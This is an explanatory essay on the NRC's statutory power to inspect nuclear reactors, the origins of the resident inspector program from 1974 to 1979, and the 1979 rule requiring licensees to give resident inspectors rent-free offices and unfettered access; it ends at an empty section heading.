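# Inspection Powers under the Atomic Energy Act and the Rule Requiring Office Space for Resident Inspectors

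## Reactor licenses and the power to inspect

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, licenses civilian nuclear reactors in the United States and inspects them during construction and operation. Some of its inspectors, called resident inspectors, are based at a single plant. The plant's owner must give them a private, rent-free office and the same access to the site as its regular employees. According to the NRC, two resident inspectors worked at each operating plant in 2026.

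Few businesses have to provide office space for their inspectors. A reactor owner must because its federal license requires it to follow the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 and the NRC's rules under that act. If the owner refuses to let an inspector in, the NRC can order it to explain the refusal, fine it or, as a last resort, revoke the license.

### The Act and the agency

Until 1954 nuclear energy was a government monopoly in the United States. Congress then rewrote the law to let private firms build and run reactors. Section 101 of the Act makes it unlawful to own, build or operate a reactor without a license, and Section 103 provides for commercial licenses. Both sections are in the chapter "Atomic Energy Licenses" in the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act updated 2024* (2025).

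The first licensing body was the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also had the job of promoting nuclear power. Congress separated the two jobs in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, and in January 1975 the new NRC took over the AEC's licensing and inspection work. The powers carried over unchanged, since the 1954 Act refers throughout to "the Commission". Section 161(n), as printed in the U.S. Code, still allows the Commission to delegate functions to a "General Manager", an officer the AEC had and the NRC does not. The section also lists the functions that the commissioners cannot delegate. Inspection is not among them, so staff can inspect on their behalf.

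In the 1970s, a company needed a construction permit to build a reactor and an operating license to run it. It usually applied for the operating license years later. The NRC now also issues a combined license that covers both stages. Section 185 of the Act treats a construction permit as a license for nearly all purposes, and "licensee" here means the holder of either a permit or a license.

### What Section 161 allows

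The inspection power is part of one sentence in section 161, a long list of things the Commission may do. As currently worded, paragraph (o) of that section lets the Commission "require by rule, regulation, or order" reports and the keeping of records, and "provide for such inspections" of licensed activities "as may be necessary to effectuate the purposes of this chapter". "This chapter" is the codifiers' term for the Act.

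The paragraph covers activities under five kinds of license: three for nuclear materials, the commercial reactor licenses of Section 103, and the medical and research licenses of Section 104. It also covers certain research that the government supports. An inspection must concern one of these activities and be necessary for some purpose of the Act.

Congress also addressed paragraph (o) to the Commission, not to the companies. It authorized the Commission to provide for inspections and left it to decide who must grant access, to which places, to whom, and on what terms. A licensee's specific duties therefore come from a rule or an order, and disputes about an inspector's rights are usually about the wording of a rule.

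Paragraph (c) separately allows the Commission to conduct investigations, hold hearings, administer oaths and issue subpoenas that require "any person to appear and testify, or to appear and produce documents". "Any person" covers more people than any provision in paragraph (o), since it includes suppliers, contractors and former employees who have never held a license. A subpoena can obtain testimony and documents, but it does not let an inspector examine a weld before concrete covers it. If the recipient ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General has to ask a federal district court for an order under Section 233 to enforce it.

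Several paragraphs of section 161 give the Commission power to make rules. Under 161(b) it sets standards for possessing and using nuclear material. Under 161(i)(3) it may regulate the "design, location, and operation of facilities" to protect health and to reduce danger to life or property, and 161(p) lets it make whatever rules the Act's purposes require. None of these paragraphs mentions an office, a resident inspector or a right to walk around a plant unannounced. The NRC relied on general grants of authority when it imposed those things, which is why it mattered so much whether it could show that they were necessary.

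### Section 50.70(a), phrase by phrase

Section 50.70 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, titled *Inspections*, turns section 161(o) into a duty for reactor owners. The rule dates from January 19, 1956, less than eighteen months after the Act. The agencies have amended it several times, and it now includes a reference to the 1974 statute that created the NRC. Paragraph (a) contains the basic duty, and paragraph (b), which the NRC added in 1979, covers office space and access for resident inspectors.

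The duty falls on "each applicant for or holder of a license", and the rule expressly counts construction permits and early site permits (approvals of a location ahead of any decision to build) as licenses. A company therefore becomes subject to inspection when it applies, before it receives a license. The rule does not list contractors or suppliers, which is a large omission on a construction site because the utility that holds the permit may employ few of the workers.

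A licensee must permit inspection by the Commission's "duly authorized representatives" of its "records, premises, activities, and of licensed materials in possession or use". Inspectors may therefore watch a crew at work and read its paperwork as well as tour the buildings. Whatever they inspect must be "related to the license", so holding a reactor license does not open a utility's coal business to NRC inspection.

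The last phrase allows only such inspection "as may be necessary to effectuate the purposes of the Act", which repeats the test in 161(o). The rule then names Section 105 of the Act, which covers antitrust, among those purposes. In the 1970s the licensing process included a review of whether a new plant would harm competition in the electricity business, so an inspector could in principle ask for records that have no bearing on radiation. Both 161(o) and the rule mention Section 105, perhaps because a reader might otherwise assume that nuclear inspectors look only at safety.

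Paragraph (a) of Section 50.70 sets necessity as the only test for an inspection and does not mention hours or notice. Paragraph (b)(3) gives resident inspectors, and other inspectors whom the NRC's regional administrator has identified in advance, "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular plant employees, provided they first show identification and follow the site's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. People often summarize the rule as a duty to admit inspectors "at any time", but those words do not appear in Section 50.70, and the closest wording is in paragraph (b)(3).

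The Act does use the phrase "at any time" in Section 182, but that section covers written statements, not inspections. It lets the Commission demand further written statements from a licensee at any time during the life of the license, to help it decide whether to change or revoke the license.

Section 40.62 of the Commission's regulations requires companies that handle source material (essentially natural uranium and thorium) to give the Commission the opportunity to inspect "at all reasonable times" and to produce their records "upon reasonable notice". A uranium mill can point to those words if an inspector arrives on a holiday and asks for ten years of records by that evening, but Section 50.70 has no such wording for reactor licensees.

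Reactors are still subject to such a limit through Part 19 of the same title, a set of rules on workers' rights and the conduct of inspections. Its "at all reasonable times" clause covers companies that operate reactors. The limit probably makes little practical difference. A power reactor runs through the night with a full crew in the control room, so it is hard to call three in the morning an unreasonable time to inspect it. In short, the reactor rule requires a licensee to permit whatever inspection of its licensed business the Act's purposes make necessary, and to give its resident inspectors the same immediate access that its own employees have.

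### How a later rule binds an existing license

A company may face a new rule a few years after it receives a license, when it has already spent heavily in reliance on the old rules. Whether the new rule applies depends on the terms the company accepted when it was licensed.

Among other conditions, Section 103 requires an applicant for a commercial license to agree to observe the Commission's safety standards and to supply the technical information that the Commission finds necessary for security and public safety. Under Section 183, each license carries the terms that the Commission prescribes by rule, according to the U.S. Code's *Terms of licenses*. Paragraph (d) also makes every license subject to the other provisions of the Act "now or hereafter in effect" and to "all valid rules and regulations of the Commission". Grammatically, "hereafter" applies only to the Act, but the U.S. Code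 provides in Section 187 that the terms of all licenses can be changed through amendments of the Act or through new rules.

On April 16, 1976, for example, the NRC issued the Union Electric Company of St. Louis two construction permits for the Callaway plant in Missouri (Vassallo, 1976). Each permit allowed the company to build a pressurized water reactor, designed to produce 3,411 megawatts of heat, on a site about five miles north of the Missouri River. Union Electric finished only the first reactor.

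Much of the permit for Unit 1 is specific to the site. For example, the company had to map the geology of every major excavation in detail and tell the NRC's staff when the mapping was under way so that they could come and look. This gave the NRC a small inspection right under the permit. The NRC also recorded in the permit that the Attorney General had not recommended an antitrust hearing and that the review under Section 105 was complete.

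Paragraph 3 sets out the general obligations. It makes the permit subject to the Act and to the Commission's rules and orders "now or hereafter in effect". Here "hereafter" plainly covers rules, and it also covers orders, which Section 183(d) does not mention.

In April 1976 no NRC rule required a permit holder to provide an office for inspectors, and the Callaway permit does not mention one. The NRC published the office-space rule on August 16, 1979, when Callaway was still under construction. Ameren, which Union Electric is now part of, dates the application for an operating license to October 19, 1979 and the first loading of fuel to June 1984. The 1979 rule applies to construction permit holders as well as to operating plants, so Union Electric had to provide an office if the NRC asked for one. Union Electric had not specifically agreed to this in 1976, and nobody had amended its permit,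 but it had agreed to follow future rules.

Without such a term, the NRC would have had to amend licenses one at a time, and each licensee could have requested a hearing on its amendment under Section 189 of the Act. A company could also have argued that its permit was a bargain with fixed terms. The phrase in the permit is not strictly essential, because Sections 183 and 187 would bind the licensee without it, but it notifies the company in a document that its managers and lenders read.

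The NRC kept the term in its *Renewed Facility Operating License* for Callaway, which again binds Union Electric to rules and orders "now or hereafter in effect". The license also includes the agency's finding that the company had substantially completed the plant in conformity with the 1976 permit.

A licensee can still challenge a new rule in court by arguing that the Commission exceeded its powers or skipped a required procedure, because section 183(d) binds licensees to "valid" rules. The NRC's own backfit rule also generally requires it to justify the cost before it imposes new requirements on the design or operation of an existing plant.

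Those self-imposed limits may grow. On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules in response to an executive order by President Trump. The order calls for "stringent thresholds" on when the agency may demand changes to a reactor's design during construction, and the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* includes new thresholds for plants licensed under two of the newer procedures. The proposal would amend Sections 50.69 and 50.71 of Part 50 but leave the inspection duty in Section 50.70 unchanged.

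### When a licensee refuses

If a utility turns an inspector away from a records room, Section 161(o) does not entitle the inspector to force the door. The NRC must rely instead on its control over the utility's license. A company called Radiation Technology later tested whether the NRC needs a warrant.

Under Section 186 of the Atomic Energy Act, the grounds for revoking a reactor license include a false statement in the application, a failure to build or operate the plant as the license requires, and a violation of the Act or of any NRC regulation. Refusing to permit an inspection falls under the last ground because it violates Section 50.70. Even if the company has broken no particular rule, Section 186 also allows revocation when an inspection reveals conditions that would have led the Commission to refuse the original license.

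Revocation is a drastic remedy, and the NRC rarely starts with it. In the 1970s its usual formal step was a show-cause order, which told the licensee to explain why the agency should not suspend, change or revoke its license or permit. The licensee could answer in writing and demand a hearing. It could then appeal to the Appeal Board, a since-abolished tribunal inside the NRC, and after that to the commissioners and the federal courts. Even a suspension was a serious threat to a utility in the middle of construction, because interest on the borrowed money kept accruing while the crews stood idle.

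Congress added civil penalties to the Act in 1969, as Section 234, giving the agency a sanction between a letter of complaint and the loss of a license. The section sets a maximum of $100,000 for each violation and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Adjustments for inflation have raised the maximum above $300,000. The NRC can impose these penalties itself after giving the company notice and a chance to respond. If a reactor earns more than the maximum fine in a day of normal running, a single fine mostly affects its owner's reputation, but a refusal that goes on for weeks is more expensive.

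Section 223 makes it a crime to willfully violate rules or orders that the Commission issued under paragraphs (b), (i) or (o) of Section 161, including the inspection rule. The section sets a maximum penalty of two years in prison and a $5,000 fine, though general federal sentencing law now permits a much larger fine. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute and must prove willfulness, so a manager who honestly believed that a record fell outside the license would have a defense.

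Most of these sanctions work best against a company that holds a license, and a contractor has no license to lose. In 1978 the contractor building Callaway for Union Electric refused to show the NRC some of its records.

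## Why inspectors were stationed at reactors, 1974 to 1979

In the mid-1970s the NRC had no program for stationing inspectors at reactors. Its inspectors worked from five regional offices, located in or near Philadelphia, Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and San Francisco according to the agency's *Revised inspection program for nuclear power plants*. They typically visited an operating plant about twice a month, for two or three days each time.

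Ernst Volgenau, who ran the NRC's Office of Inspection and Enforcement, described the weaknesses of this system in *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977), a paper he sent to the commissioners that May as SECY-77-138A. He wrote that an inspector spent about 25 percent of his time on site and most of the rest in the regional office, preparing for visits and writing them up. Even at the plant he mostly read. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider 1980) put the time regional inspectors spent watching work at roughly a fifth of their time on site. Combined with Volgenau's figure, that comes to about two hours in a 40-hour week.

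The NRC relied on records partly by choice. The licensee was responsible for safety, and the agency's job was to check that the licensee had a sound system for controlling its own work. Volgenau's paper repeats the agency's belief that "safety cannot be inspected into a plant". But an inspector who reads that a crew tested a pump has to trust whoever signed the form. Critics complained that the NRC made too few inspections and spent too little time at the plants, with too much of that time going to paperwork. Volgenau's staff thought the existing program was technically adequate but warned that a program that failed to convince the public would always be controversial.

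### The trial of 1974 to 1976

The Atomic Energy Commission had proposed an alternative in early 1974, a few months before Congress voted to break it up. In June the Commission began a two-year trial with two inspectors. Each moved near two reactor sites and divided his time between them, so the trial covered four sites. One was the D. C. Cook plant in Bridgman, Michigan. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, dates the end of the trial to October 1976.

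The inspection office judged the results itself and found that the two men spent more time on site and knew the plants better, and that the NRC had a better idea of what was going on there. Licensees paid more attention to the rules when they saw an inspector more often. They also accepted him more readily, which made it easier for him to get records and work on his own. The office detected no loss of objectivity. It recommended the arrangement wherever three or more operating reactors were within about 25 miles of each other.

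This evidence is thin because the trial had only two inspectors, too few to show much about how a hundred would behave, and because the office had an interest in an idea that would enlarge its staff. The trial was also milder than the program that followed. Its inspectors moved between two sites, whereas a resident has a single plant and sees the same managers every day. The finding on objectivity is therefore weak evidence about full-time residence, and Volgenau's staff acknowledged that full-time residence carried a greater risk.

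### The choice among five programs

Volgenau's paper compared the existing program with four ways of putting inspectors closer to reactors. His staff estimated what each would require in fiscal year 1981, when they expected any new program to be fully running.

| Program | Inspection office staff | Cost (millions) | Hours on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional inspectors only (the existing program) | 925 | $43.1 | 175,000 |
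| Some inspectors living near clusters of sites | 1,098 | $51.3 | 220,000 |
| At least one full-time inspector at every reactor site | 1,147 | $55.4 | 375,000 |
| Inspectors on site around the clock at operating reactors | 1,410 | $66.9 | 825,000 |
| Full-time inspectors, plus one always in each control room | 1,784 | $80.5 | 1,320,000 |

The cluster program, which was closest to the trial, cost almost as much as full-time residence but produced about 60 percent as many hours. Under the program, plants received extra attention based on their location, regardless of performance.

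The staff rejected placing an inspector in every control room. Such an inspector would need the training of a senior reactor operator but would have almost nothing to do unless the operators made a mistake. In an emergency, he might make things worse if the operators deferred to him on decisions that were theirs to make.

Volgenau said the most difficult choice was between full-time and round-the-clock inspection. Round-the-clock inspection would more than double the hours on site but require 263 more people. His staff doubted that the extra hours would be worth much, since little significant work went on outside the day shift and a full-time inspector could cover all the key events. They also doubted that good inspectors would stay in a job that consisted largely of quiet nights.

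By the table's figures, full-time residence cost about $61 for each hour it added to the existing program, and going from there to round-the-clock inspection cost only about $26 for each hour added. The case against night coverage therefore depended entirely on the judgment that those hours were worth little.

Volgenau recommended full-time residence, although his staff rated it the option with the greatest risk of compromising inspectors' objectivity. They proposed to limit the risk by choosing inspectors carefully, checking their backgrounds, moving them periodically and sending regional inspectors and special teams to inspect the same plants. President Carter had already asked the NRC in April 1977 to put resident inspectors at power reactors, and the commissioners approved the program in June.

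The study also assumed that the government would supply the residents' offices, and it warned that the NRC might have to change its regulations to give the residents "free and unaccompanied access". The agency dealt with both matters in the office-space rule, which it proposed in May 1978.

### The start of the program and its three purposes

In July 1977, Volgenau told the commissioners which eight sites would get resident inspectors first (*Resident Inspection Program*, 1977). The list did not include Three Mile Island. His office had deliberately chosen a mix of sites that covered all five regions and several reactor types, with some plants under construction and others running, and some sites with many known problems and others with few.

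The NRC did not obtain funding until July 1978, and it generally dates the program's start to mid-1978. It had planned to have 22 resident inspectors on site by the end of September but had eight, mainly because it was hard to move people and their families at short notice. By the end of December it had 18, two of them at fuel facilities.

In a draft public announcement in May 1979, John Davis, the office's acting director, said that stationing inspectors on site was meant to increase direct observation, make an inspector more readily available in an accident, and make unannounced inspections easier (Davis 1979, *Amendments to 10 CFR 50 and 70*).

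Resident inspectors were meant to address the problem of the two hours a week through direct observation. A resident could watch a whole test, including the steps before and after the recorded part, and return the next day to check whether the licensee had fixed a fault.

Whether an inspector was available in an accident depended on where he lived. Most resident inspectors lived near their plants, and licensees called them at home. Greher and colleagues describe an inspector in the Midwest whom the licensee called late at night after the reactor shut down automatically. He went back to the plant, looked at the situation and told headquarters there was no serious problem, and the NRC could then give the press reliable information.

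Visiting inspectors had difficulty surprising a plant. Officials in the inspection office said that utility managers could generally predict when a particular inspection would happen, and that getting through a plant's entrance could take half an hour, which might be warning enough. A resident inspector already worked inside the plant and could come in at night or on a weekend without a long journey. The NRC reported that residents made more off-hours inspections than regional staff did.

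Some utilities disputed all of this. In comments on the proposed office rule in 1978, Baltimore Gas and Electric argued that residents would not significantly increase observation, be more available in an emergency or make surprise inspections easier, and that they would duplicate the work of its own quality assurance department. The NRC's staff answered such objections by citing the 1977 study.

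### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on March 28, 1979, and part of the reactor core melted. By then the resident program was several months old and the proposed office rule had been public for ten months, so the accident cannot have been the reason for either.

No resident inspector was assigned to Three Mile Island. Davis attached to his May 1979 paper a list of the 20 power plants that had resident inspectors. The list includes two plants in Pennsylvania, Peach Bottom and Susquehanna, but not Three Mile Island.

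It is impossible to know whether a resident inspector would have made a difference. He would probably have been at home at that hour, since the NRC had decided against night coverage. In the first minutes of the accident, emergency feedwater could not reach the steam generators because two valves that should have been open were closed. An inspector who routinely checked valve positions could conceivably have found them closed in the preceding days.

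The NRC first responded by adding that kind of checking. In July 1979 Victor Stello, the new director of the inspection office, proposed another resident for every reactor unit that was operating or in final testing, in addition to the one responsible for the site. A plant with two units would have three residents. In *Unit Resident Inspectors*, Stello (1979) told the commissioners that the NRC's confidence in licensees' safety performance was "not as high as the staff would like". The new inspectors would spend their time on independent checks. They would check whether valves and switches were in the right position in a rotating sample of safety systems, follow selected tests from calibrating the instruments to returning the equipment to service, and redo the calculations themselves.

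Stello also reported that the NRC had received suggestions, "even demands", for inspection around the clock. His staff still considered this inefficient because most maintenance and testing took place by day, the same reason given in 1977. That is a fair argument if the aim is to observe work, but a weaker one if the aim is to have an inspector at hand in an accident, because a reactor can fail at any hour.

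The commissioners approved an expanded program in late July, three months before the presidential commission on the accident reported. The version the NRC put into effect was somewhat smaller than Stello's proposal. Sites with one or two units would get a senior resident and one other resident, and sites with three units would get a senior resident and two others. The original plan called for 76 residents by the end of fiscal year 1980, and the new one called for 157, including seven at Three Mile Island. At the end of November 1979, the NRC had 57 residents in place and had selected another 60.

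After the inquiries, the NRC included resident inspectors in its Three Mile Island Action Plan, the list of reforms it adopted in response to the accident. The plan required at least one resident at every operating site and more at sites with several units. By 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC had met the minimum of one per site.

### The General Accounting Office review

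The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the resident inspector program in 1979 at the request of the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works. Its staff interviewed officials at NRC headquarters and three of the five regional offices, visited two nuclear plants, and talked to a utility and to industry and consumer groups. GAO published its report, *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), on November 15.

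GAO supported stationing inspectors at reactors. It thought that residents and regional inspectors together would be better than either alone, though it did not claim that a resident could necessarily prevent another Three Mile Island. Its main criticism was that the NRC had sent residents to plants to watch work and had then given them routine inspections that consisted mainly of reviewing records. At operating reactors, for instance, they had to inspect the utility's organization, administration and quality assurance program every week. One resident told the NRC that many procedures were of a "cookbook nature" and feared that inspectors would miss significant problems because they had no time to look for them.

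Residents estimated in an NRC questionnaire that clerical work took 20 to 25 percent of their time on average, and a few put it as high as 60 percent. Some spent about 15 percent of their time just collecting mail. The NRC would not have letters delivered to the plant because the utility might tamper with them, so inspectors drove to a post office that could be 25 or 30 miles away.

The NRC's own account came four months later. A House committee had worried in 1978 that residents would lose their objectivity and that no one person could know enough to oversee an entire plant, and it had asked for an evaluation. Elliott Greher of the inspection office wrote the reply with two consultants from Teknekron Research. They reported that residents spent 53 percent of their working time on inspection, compared with about 25 percent for regional inspectors, and concluded that stationing inspectors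 at plants had roughly doubled inspection time. Their more detailed table, which counts investigations for both groups, gives regional inspectors nearly 29 percent, so the increase was a little less than double.

The two accounts are compatible because they measure different things. The NRC counted hours of inspection, which included reading logbooks, while GAO asked what the inspectors were looking at. Neither published the share of residents' time spent watching work, which was the first of the program's stated purposes. Greher and colleagues conceded that many residents thought they would do more good by probing areas they knew to be weak than by completing the prescribed procedures.

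The NRC's report was more favorable about benefits that are harder to count. Licensees told the interviewers that residents cleared up questions quickly and did not disrupt the plant. Many agreed that people are more careful when someone is watching, but would not say that residents had improved safety. The report said it was too early for definitive judgments, since only 12 sites had had a resident for a full year.

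GAO could not judge the effect on safety either, because the NRC had never set goals to measure it against. Some officials had noticed that residents were citing fewer violations than expected. One resident had reported 14 in a year and another only two. One official suspected a loss of objectivity, while another thought that residents might be passing their violations to regional inspectors. Greher and colleagues pointed out that a low count could also mean the plant had become more careful. Without an independent check on the plant or the inspector, the count cannot be interpreted.

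The NRC had created a team to provide that check, but the team had lost staff to the accident investigation. In about two years it had evaluated the management of five reactor sites, none of which had a resident. In the meantime the agency relied on rules of conduct. Residents could not carpool with plant employees or attend utility-sponsored events, and they would stay at one site for no more than three to five years. GAO thought the rules were necessary but expected a lone inspector in a small town to have trouble staying objective, because plant employees might be the only people there with a similar background.

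GAO also found that the NRC had not decided what a resident should do in an accident. When GAO asked what he should do if he saw a safety valve open that ought to be closed, some officials said he should only observe, and others said he should at least speak up. Something similar had happened at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open for more than two hours before anyone stopped the leak. Training was another weakness. A resident received seven days on a reactor simulator, compared with two to three months for someone seeking an operator's license, and the simulator might be based on a different manufacturer's design from the reactor at his plant.

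GAO recommended that the NRC have residents observe more and review fewer records, give them administrative help, define their role and train them to a level comparable to a reactor operator's. It also recommended that the NRC send residents first to the plants with the worst records. Regional offices had quotas to fill, so some residents had gone wherever inspectors were willing to move. GAO also asked the NRC to coordinate residents' work with that of the regional offices, rebuild the evaluation team and decide how to measure results.

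NRC officials agreed with the report's main points. In February 1980 the NRC issued new procedures for operating plants that moved resident inspectors toward independent verification, and a statement of their role during an incident.

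## The 1979 rule on office space and unfettered access

When the first resident inspectors moved to their plants in 1978, they had no legal right to office space there. On May 9 of that year, the NRC's *Facilities and Access for Resident Inspectors* (1978) had proposed requiring licensees to provide it. The NRC published the final rule on August 16, 1979, in the Federal Register (1979), the government's daily journal of rules and notices. The rule took effect on September 17 as paragraph (b) of Section 50.70.

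Between the two versions, the NRC received 26 comments, most of them hostile. It rewrote the provisions on office size and inspector access but refused to pay rent.

### From the proposal to the final text

The proposal required a licensee to provide a rent-free office for the inspectors' exclusive use whenever the director of the NRC's inspection office asked for one. The minimum size was larger for a trailer than for a room in the plant's office building. Inspectors would have "immediate access" to the plant once they had identified themselves and complied with its access controls. According to the proposal's introduction, this meant the same access as employees had, but the text of the rule did not mention employees.

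| Subject | Proposal, May 1978 | Final rule, August 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Room in the site's office complex | At least 250 square feet | Adequate for a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting NRC staff, and generally commensurate with other offices at the site; 250 square feet as a guide |
| Trailer or separate module | At least 300 square feet, with toilets and any necessary emergency alarms | Same standard and same guide as for a room |
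| Access | "Immediate access" | "Immediate unfettered access", equivalent to that of regular plant employees |
| Grounds for limiting access | Access controls, and otherwise only the inspector's own safety | Access controls for security, radiological protection and personal safety |

John Davis of the inspection office summarized the comments in SECY-79-327, the paper he sent to the commissioners on May 11, 1979. He counted ten respondents who objected to providing free space, sixteen who called the space requirement excessive and arbitrary, and eight who were concerned about access. Several raised more than one of these points.

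The total of 26 overstates the number of independent views. General Atomics, a reactor and fuel company, appears twice, the first time only because it asked for more information. One law firm forwarded the comments of Rochester Gas & Electric. Georgia Power and another law firm took the same position as Wisconsin Electric. Most of the rest came from utilities, their suppliers and their lawyers.

Only two commenters clearly supported the rule. The State of Rhode Island thought that resident inspectors would help state authorities and improve their communication with the NRC. The Environmental Coalition on Nuclear Power wanted the NRC to adopt the rule as proposed, consider a team of three inspectors at each site, and let inspectors shut a plant down if they found a safety problem. Davis replied that the NRC would consider larger teams. He did not respond to the suggestion about shutdowns,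 and the rule does not give resident inspectors the power to order them.

### The size of the office

Many utilities compared the proposed office with what their own managers had. Commonwealth Edison said 250 square feet was more than it gave many of its department heads and suggested 140. Offshore Power Systems, which planned to build floating nuclear plants, gave its professional engineers 150 square feet. United Nuclear suggested between a third and a half of the proposed area. The Omaha Public Power District said the manager of its Fort Calhoun plant had a smaller office than the NRC wanted for inspectors. Yankee Atomic had no room that large at its plant. Carolina Power & Light asked why an inspector in a trailer needed 50 square feet more than one in a building.

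These comparisons were somewhat unfair, because the NRC's room had to hold a secretary and visiting staff as well as the inspector. But the commenters had a point that a fixed minimum suited to a large new station could be unreasonable at a small old one. Rochester Gas & Electric suggested a qualitative requirement, with the square footage as an alternative or a guideline, and the NRC adopted essentially that approach in paragraph (b)(2).

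The change gave licensees more flexibility but less certainty. Under the proposal, a company that set aside 250 square feet would have known that it had met the minimum area. Both versions make the office subject to the director's approval, but the director's judgment matters more in the final rule because it has no fixed minimum. The proposal would also have protected licensees at larger sites by limiting the extra space for each additional inspector to the minimum for the first one. Paragraph (b)(2) of the final rule dropped that limit and provides only that the NRC may request "additional space".

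The NRC soon used the rule. In December 1979 Victor Stello wrote to the Long Island Lighting Company, which was building the Shoreham plant in New York and already provided office space for an inspector. He thanked the company for cooperating and told it that the number of resident inspectors would rise to two by October 1981 and that the NRC would add a part-time secretary. He suggested that the company plan for more office space and asked for its plans within 60 days.

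### Privacy, services and furniture

Paragraph (b)(1) changed much less. It requires the licensee to supply heat, air conditioning, light, electrical outlets and janitorial services. Rochester Gas & Electric had understood the proposal to require a janitor who worked only for the NRC, because a single sentence covered both the services and the inspectors' "exclusive use" of the space. The final rule lists the services in a separate sentence, so "exclusive use" applies only to the space.

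The office must also be "convenient to and have full access to the facility" and give the inspector "both visual and acoustic privacy". Public Service Company of Indiana wanted the privacy requirement to match what a licensee gave its own staff. The NRC accepted that comparison for the size of the room but not for privacy, so a licensee must provide a private office even if its own engineers share an open floor. The notice does not explain why, but an inspector needs to telephone the regional office without the licensee hearing, and a worker who wants to report a bad weld may stay silent if a supervisor can see or overhear the conversation.

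The Commission provides all the furniture, supplies and communication equipment, so it owns the things an inspector uses to do his work. The licensee provides only what it would have to provide for any room in the building. The rule does not fully secure the office against the licensee. The licensee's janitors may clean it, and the rule does not mention locks or keys, although the NRC would not trust plants to handle its resident inspectors' mail.

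### Who should pay

Florida Power & Light made the most serious legal objection, arguing that requiring free office space violated the Fifth Amendment's ban on taking private property for public use without just compensation. General Atomics compared the requirement with quartering troops, since the government was making a company give space to the official sent to watch it. The comparison fails as a legal claim because the Third Amendment, which forbids the peacetime quartering of soldiers in a house without the owner's consent, does not cover inspectors at reactor sites.

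Other companies saw the requirement to provide an office as a disguised fee. Westinghouse's nuclear fuel division said it amounted to charging for inspections without authorization from Congress. Several commenters cited two 1974 Supreme Court decisions in which the Court said that agencies could charge a company for a specific service to it but could not use fees to recover the cost of regulating an industry for the public's benefit. Carolina Power & Light added that the NRC's annual inspection fees already reflected the rent the agency paid for its offices, which implied that licensees would pay for space twice. Union Electric, then building Callaway, would have had to alter its buildings and wanted the NRC to reimburse it.

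The NRC's lawyers reviewed the question and stood by their original opinion that the requirement was "not unconstitutional or otherwise illegal". Davis also refused to adjust the fees, because he considered the office essentially like any other requirement that makes a licensee spend money on public health and safety. The final notice in the Federal Register added that other federal agencies with continuous inspection programs required companies to provide facilities for inspectors. It did not name the agencies, but the Department of Agriculture, for example, requires slaughterhouses to give meat inspectors a rent-free office.

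Davis's comparison is a good answer to Westinghouse. Licensees pay for fire doors and radiation monitors that the NRC requires, and nobody calls the cost a fee. It is a weaker answer to Florida Power & Light, because a fire door belongs to the licensee and protects its plant, while the licensee has to hand the office over to the government. Other agencies' practice shows that the requirement was not unusual, but not that it was constitutional. In his paper, Davis gave the lawyers' conclusion but not their reasoning.

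Westinghouse also complained that the NRC had not published a value-impact statement, a comparison of the rule's costs and benefits. Davis replied that the 1977 study served this purpose because it was the basis for the decision to station inspectors at plants. But that study assumed that the government would supply the offices, so it cannot have weighed the cost of making licensees supply them. It therefore did not answer the objection, although the sums were small and a proper analysis would probably have favored the rule.

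### Access equal to that of employees

Most of the utilities that objected to the access clause did not want to keep inspectors out. Wisconsin Electric was willing to treat resident inspectors like its own employees but objected to immediate and unlimited access for as many people as the NRC chose. The law firm Conner, Moore & Corber thought inspectors should follow the same security requirements as plant workers. At Yankee Atomic's plant, even regular employees needed permission to enter vital areas, which contain equipment essential to safety.

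General Atomics was more worried about safety. It believed that unescorted access could be dangerous if the NRC took it too far, and that such access conflicted with the "two-man rule", which forbids anyone to enter certain areas alone. Rochester Gas & Electric suggested that a licensee should not have to admit an inspector if the employees needed to answer his questions were unavailable.

The NRC solved this in paragraph (b)(3) by moving the comparison with employees from the introduction into the rule. An inspector therefore completes the site's security and radiation training, as an employee would, and can then enter without an escort. He must also follow any two-man rule that applies to employees. The licensee cannot ask him to wait for a manager if its employees do not have to wait for one. This excludes Rochester's suggestion, at least for entry to the plant, though the rule does not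 require anyone to be available to answer questions.

The wording went through several drafts. On March 26, 1979, two days before the accident at Three Mile Island, Al Kenneke of the NRC's Office of Policy Evaluation sent comments on the latest draft, which gave access to "the assigned inspector". Kenneke warned that at a site with two resident inspectors, a licensee might read this as giving access to only one of them. The staff changed the phrase to "any NRC resident inspector assigned to that site". At his suggestion, they also inserted "regular" before "plant employees".

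Kenneke also noticed that "immediate access" had become "immediate unfettered access", apparently to make clear that inspectors could go without an escort. He thought some readers might see this as a change of substance and suggested that the published notice explain it. The staff replied that it was "merely a wording change", since an inspector begins reviewing the plant's work as soon as he enters. The NRC's published notice explained the comparison with employees but not the word "unfettered".

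Kenneke was right to want an explanation. "Immediate" refers only to time, so a licensee that produces an escort within a minute has given immediate access. But the escort works for the licensee, and workers may behave differently or say less in the escort's presence. "Unfettered" rules out escorts. The reference to employees would probably have ruled them out anyway, because regular employees do not need escorts, but "unfettered" makes the rule clearer.

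The standard does not specify which employees it means, however. A shift supervisor may be able to enter the control room and all the vital areas, while a payroll clerk can enter neither. The rule's purpose suggests comparing an inspector with employees whose work takes them all over the plant, but a licensee could argue for a comparison with employees who have less access.

The right to unfettered access covers only resident inspectors and other inspectors whom the regional director has identified. The notice limited the second group to people expected to carry out several inspections at the plant in a given year. For an inspector who rarely visited, the NRC considered a briefing sufficient for unescorted access to most of the site, but not to vital areas, radiation areas or contaminated areas. This limit met part of Wisconsin Electric's objection, though the NRC still decided which inspectors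 were on the list.

The final rule also gave licensees more grounds for limiting access. The proposal allowed limits only as needed for the inspector's own safety. The final rule recognizes security and radiological controls as well, which protect the plant and the people in it.

Several utilities wanted resident inspectors to escort other NRC visitors, to save their own staff the work. Davis agreed that residents could do this but would not put it in the rule, because he did not want to burden them with escort duty.

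### Trade secrets and other objections

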